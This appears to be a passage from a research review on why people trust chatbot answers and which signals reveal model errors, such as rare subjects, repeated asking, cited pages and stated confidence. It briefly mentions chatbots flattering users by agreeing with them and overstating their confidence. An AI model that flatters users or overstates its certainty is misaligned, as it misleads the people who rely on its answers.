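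There is no good evidence that people overtrust chatbots more on mundane topics. The UK survey measured only trust by topic, and the accuracy figures come from separate tests of chatbots on public services and voting, which didn't measure trust. We can't combine these results, because the share of people who trust chatbots "at least somewhat" isn't a probability that an answer is right.

Even if a study found more excess trust on mundane topics than on contested ones, the incentive heuristic might not be the cause. Suppose people give every answer a 90% chance of being right, and a chatbot is right 94% of the time on contested topics and 86% of the time on mundane ones. Excess trust would be 4 points on mundane topics and −4 on contested ones. This matches the predicted pattern, even though nobody considered motives.

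No published study seems to have varied the apparent motive, the topic and the correctness of a chatbot's answers together. *The Decision to Verify* comes closest. It varied the chatbot's tone and whether its answers were right, but nothing in the experiment suggested that anyone might gain from a wrong answer. The last step of the claim is therefore untested, but the UK survey suggests that motive is unlikely to have a large effect, at least at the level of whole topics.

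### Other reasons for misplaced trust

People may believe wrong answers on mundane topics because the wording is fluent, because they assume that questions easy for humans are easy for chatbots, or because they trust chatbots too much in general.

Fluent wording has the best experimental support, because Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations and saw confidence change. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar result by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbots' answers in three rounds and found that they relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The researchers also changed the evaluation method between rounds, so it is hard to know which change was responsible.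 However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no sign that the style of an explanation had much effect on people's calibration, which depended more on the dataset.

People may also trust a chatbot more on some topics than others because of its wording. If it adds caveats to its answers about vaccines but states a savings limit flatly, they may trust the savings answer more.

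How difficult a question seems is the hardest factor to separate from the incentive heuristic, because many mundane questions, such as the one about the ISA limit, also look easy.

**General overtrust** fits the UK survey best, since it predicts similar trust on every topic. People could overtrust chatbots because they believe machines have no motives, which would be the incentive heuristic applied to the chatbot as a whole. But they might also trust chatbots because chatbots are usually right or seem clever.

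| Explanation | Equally difficult mundane and contested questions, with answers in the same style | What should change people's trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive heuristic, topic by topic | More trust in the mundane answers | Learning that somebody gains from a wrong answer |
| Fluent wording | No difference | A longer or more polished answer |
| Ideas of difficulty | No difference | Learning that the question is harder than it looks |
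| General overtrust | No difference, with too much trust in both | Learning how often the chatbot is wrong |

These explanations don't exclude one another. Someone might trust chatbots too much in general and also be swayed by a long answer.

### An experiment to separate them

The water-filter experiment would test whether a warning about companies makes people check more. To compare all four explanations, researchers would also need to use many questions instead of one, and vary whether the answers were right and how they were written.

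Researchers could begin by collecting a random sample of questions people have asked chatbots. One group of people would rate how hard each question looked, how much a mistake would matter and whether anyone would gain from a false answer. Experts would mark a current chatbot's answers, and a second group would estimate the chance that each answer was right. Comparing those estimates with the experts' marks would give the excess trust for mundane and contested questions, without the distortion caused by choosing questions the model is likely to fail.

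The next stage would look for causes by having researchers prepare a right answer and a wrong one for each question, each in a short, plain version and a long, polished one. Participants would read one of the warnings from the water-filter experiment, adapted to the question, or no warning. Another group would read that the chatbot's owner earns a commission from companies that gain from a wrong answer. If only the warning about the owner reduced trust, people would be considering the owner's motives but ignoring those of the companies.

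Participants should be able to search the web, and their pay should depend on how accurate their estimates are. For example, researchers could deduct the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. People would then earn the most on average by giving their honest estimate.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the researchers want to know whether the warning about companies reduces trust by 5 percentage points more on mundane questions than on contested ones, and people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. If each person rated one answer, the researchers would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, but people who see several wrong answers may become suspicious of the rest. Most of the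 answers each person sees should therefore be right, as they would be in ordinary use.

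## Other signals of model error and how well people use them

A signal helps readers only if errors are more common when it is present and readers notice it and act on it. People use motive as a signal, at least when judging websites, but nobody has shown that it predicts a chatbot's errors. Readers can also use features of the question, disagreement between repeated answers, and the pages a chatbot cites, all without help. The chatbot's own confidence would be the most convenient signal, but developers would have to change their products to make it dependable.

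### Features of the question

Some warning signs are visible before the answer appears.

| Feature of the question | Example | Quick check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few people have written about the subject | A village library's opening hours | Find the library's own page |
| The answer may have changed recently | This year's savings limit | Look for the tax year on an official page |
| The rule varies by place | A maternity grant that Scotland doesn't offer | Name the place in the question, then look for a page from that place |
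| The answer is an exact number or a citation | A fee, or the name of a court case | Search for the figure or the title |

The evidence that these features predict errors is strongest for rare subjects, because Zhao and colleagues compared the same models on well-known and little-known names. For recent changes and local rules, the evidence is mostly collections of mistakes, which don't show how much more often chatbots go wrong on these topics.

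Invented citations are similar. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a database of more than 1,400 cases over three years in which courts have dealt with AI errors. But nobody counts the correct citations that lawyers get from chatbots, so an error rate can't be calculated from the database.

A feature also has to be selective. As an invented example, suppose 30% of someone's questions have one of these features, and a chatbot gets 12% of those wrong and 4% of the rest. Checking only the flagged questions would find 56% of the errors, while the same number of random checks would find 30%. Someone who flagged every answer containing a number might flag nearly everything and lose most of this advantage.

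Readers can also miss the feature. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), a student who had accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar area of tax law concluded that people need to understand the field to judge such answers. Someone who doesn't know that a grant differs in Scotland has no reason to look for a Scottish page. They could ask the chatbot where the grant's rules apply and when they last changed. The reply might be wrong too, but it would give them something specific to look up.

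### Asking again

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot 100 questions twice, starting a new conversation each time so that the first answer can't influence the second. The chatbot has learned the right answer to 76 of them and always gives it. For another 16, it picks at random from four answers, one of which is right. It has learned a wrong answer to the other 8, such as last year's savings limit, and always gives that.

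| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second answer is the same | 77 | 11 |
| Second answer is different | 3 | 9 |

If the reader checks only the 12 questions whose answers differed, they find 9 of the 20 errors. If they checked 12 questions at random, they would find about 2. Asking more times would expose nearly all the guesses but none of the 8 learned errors, so a reader who treats agreement as confirmation will become more confident in wrong answers such as last year's savings limit.

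In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models declined to answer whenever two attempts disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's scores imply that this rule caught about two-thirds of the model's errors, and that about a third of the answers it ruled out were right. The rule may miss a larger share of errors on other tasks, since many of the failures on the easy tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* came from prompts that a model got wrong every time.

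In a more precise version called semantic entropy, a program collects many answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they vary. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite an average AUC of 0.79 for this method across 30 combinations of model and task. That is much better than the roughly 0.6 people achieved by reading explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, although the questions were different.

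In an experiment with 308 participants, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. A chatbot normally gives one answer, so a reader has to ask again to see whether the answer changes. If the chatbot searches the web, both answers may come from the same page, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence that they are right.

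### Opening the cited pages

In the same experiment, clickable sources, unlike explanations, made people rely both more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

This benefit depends on whether people open the links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* mentions an earlier experiment in which participants rarely clicked on them, and the browser logs described above showed much the same. The links also don't always support the answer. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* reports an audit in which citation accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80% across AI search tools. Longer lists of links didn't make the answers more reliable.

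Links are therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. To check an answer, readers have to open the linked page and find the claim, which may take only a few seconds with the browser's search if the claim is a figure. They should also check the date and the country, because a genuine government page can show last year's limit.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers, 30% of which were wrong, either against a PDF or with automated help finding support for them. The automated help made people faster, but those whose supporting information came from a language model also trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers. A second model's account of the evidence can contain errors too, so it is a poor substitute for the passage itself.

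### Asking how confident the model is

A reader can ask a chatbot how likely its answer is to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, so a stated confidence of 90% deserves less weight than it seems to. Higher confidence did generally go with higher accuracy, though, so a stated confidence of 60% is still a useful warning.

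Stated confidence also varied too little with difficulty. In one of the tests, LifeEval, researchers gave a model a person's sex and current age and asked it to predict their age at death. They then asked for the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and calculated the real chance from official US life tables.

| How close the prediction had to be | Average stated confidence | Actual chance of being right |
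| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The actual chance rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Someone who took the stated confidence literally would trust the hardest predictions far too much and the easiest ones slightly too little.

Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval, with an average correlation of 0.94 between their stated confidence and the actual chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Current chatbots may therefore be better at judging their chances than the overall averages suggest. But LifeEval makes the difficulty obvious, since 1 year is clearly a harder target than 20, while a question about a charity's tax deadline gives no such clue.

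A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration.

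A reader could try this by opening a new conversation, presenting the answer as their own idea and asking how likely it is to be right. The benefit may be smaller than the experiment suggests. The researchers asked about all four options for each multiple-choice question, and three of the four were wrong, so anything that made the models less confident in every option would have improved their calibration. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users might also overrate an idea presented as the user's own.

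### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

Most people will never ask a model for a confidence percentage, but they pay attention to its wording. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. But an ordinary chatbot's wording often has little to do with the model's internal confidence.

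The researchers estimated the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings of explanations where the two already matched. In those cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using old models, and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence.

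The matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across the experiments with these questions, participants who rejected the model's answer chose the right one 33% of the time, while the answer they had rejected was right 39% of the time. They had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to replace its answer. Readers at home could look up the answer, so the matched wording would probably be more useful to them than to the participants.

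Yona and colleagues argue that developers should make this kind of wording a goal. They define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning doesn't count. In their proposal, a model expresses confidence when it would give the same answer if asked again, and doubt when it would probably give a conflicting one. Adding the same caution to every answer wouldn't meet this standard, because readers couldn't use it to decide which answers to check.

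Their case rests largely on how many right answers a model would withhold if it abstained instead. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. A model that expressed doubt could give all of these answers and mark the ones that need checking.

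This argument may be too pessimistic about abstention. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores in Artificial Analysis' October 2026 results suggest that a model can now avoid most errors without becoming useless, although the scores don't show how often it declined to answer questions it would have got right.

Developers also might not want such a model, or be able to train one. People may prefer decisive answers, though Yona and colleagues reply that a model could mark a single doubtful date or line of code without hedging the whole answer. They also acknowledge that a model might learn to sound uncertain whenever a question mentions something obscure, without using its internal confidence. Moon found that small changes in wording greatly affected how often models abstained, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

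Even if the proposal worked perfectly, it would miss errors that the model repeats consistently, just as asking twice does, because it defines uncertainty by whether the model's answers conflict. A model that always gives last year's savings limit would state it confidently. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can fix them.

### Warnings and lessons

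Researchers at Boston University tested whether telling people about ChatGPT's specific weaknesses makes them check its answers more, Scientific American reports. They warned students that it tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

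Some students already trusted ChatGPT's mathematical ability, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, said that the warning was "overridden by competing pressures" and by trust in AI for certain tasks. The warnings were about competence, not motives, so the result for summaries shows that people can act on information about competence alone. The result for mathematics suggests that they may not do so when it contradicts what they already believe. Current models rarely fail at mathematics, so ignoring that warning might be the better decision.

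A broader lesson about AI can make people reject right answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong. About half of the students had first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it, while the others had read only a general introduction.

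| | General introduction | Full lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19% | 37% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, while the one in the second row was statistically significant. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time and the lesson had the same effects, people would reject about 16 more right answers and less than one more wrong answer in every 100. They might still work out the right answers themselves, but they would spend time doing so for very little benefit.

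These estimates are rough because the study had only 36 students, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce overreliance on AI. Students who spent longer deciding accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones, so taking more time didn't clearly improve their judgment either.

Correcting a specific falsehood seems to work better than discrediting AI in general. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, some of whom read a misleading AI-written article. Neither a brief disclaimer nor an advance explanation of why AI can mislead significantly reduced the article's influence. Debunking the false claims did, and debunking combined with the advance explanation eliminated the article's influence. But most of the mistakes that chatbots make in private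 conversations are never debunked.

Changing the task may help more than a warning. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students randomly assigned to a reflection condition accepted less of ChatGPT's wrong advice. Scientific American describes an experiment at the Wharton business school in which feedback after each question and cash for right answers made people defer less to faulty AI, though neither stopped them completely. Ordinary users rarely get such feedback, although lawyers do when a judge catches their mistakes. One lawyer in Alabama promised not to cite invented cases again and then cited another at the end of the next sentence, so the problem can persist even after a judge has intervened.

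The public seems to want more practical advice than chatbots usually provide. Kelley and colleagues asked people to highlight what they liked and disliked in possible notices about AI. People preferred reminders to check the results over statements that AI makes mistakes, which most already knew. Some wanted to know how to check quickly, and one asked which categories of answer were more reliable. People don't necessarily follow the notices they like, but a notice such as "This limit changes every April; check the date on the official page" would at least address both requests.

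### The time that checking takes

One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents explained why they didn't check: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Even a good signal can take more time to use than it saves. In the example with 100 questions, suppose each check takes two minutes. If asking a question again takes 20 seconds, the reader spends 57 minutes finding 9 errors, and random checks would find about 6 in that time. If asking again takes a minute, the reader spends just over two hours, and random checks would find about 12. Asking again is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 40 seconds, or if the reader does it only for questions where a mistake would matter.

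Developers, unlike ordinary users, can change the product. They could remove most of this work by having it generate the second answer in the background and highlight any claim that changed. They could also show the supporting passage and its date beside a figure, so that the reader wouldn't have to search the page.

Some checks need skill as well as time. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, distinguishes easy checks with a clear end from open-ended ones, which can require nearly as much skill as doing the work. Looking up a savings limit is the first kind, and judging a whole retirement plan is the second. People who routinely hand over a task may also lose the skill they need to check it. The paper cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand school students in which unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor improved their practice results but lowered their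 marks in a later exam taken without it.

Wei and Shang (2026), in *Beyond checking*, distinguish between starting a check, doing it well, and getting the right result. Surveys mostly measure whether people start a check. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, 91.6% of students endorsed verifying AI output, but fewer reported getting better at judging its accuracy. A reader without that skill could check a retirement plan by looking up each limit and tax rate separately and asking a qualified adviser about the rest.
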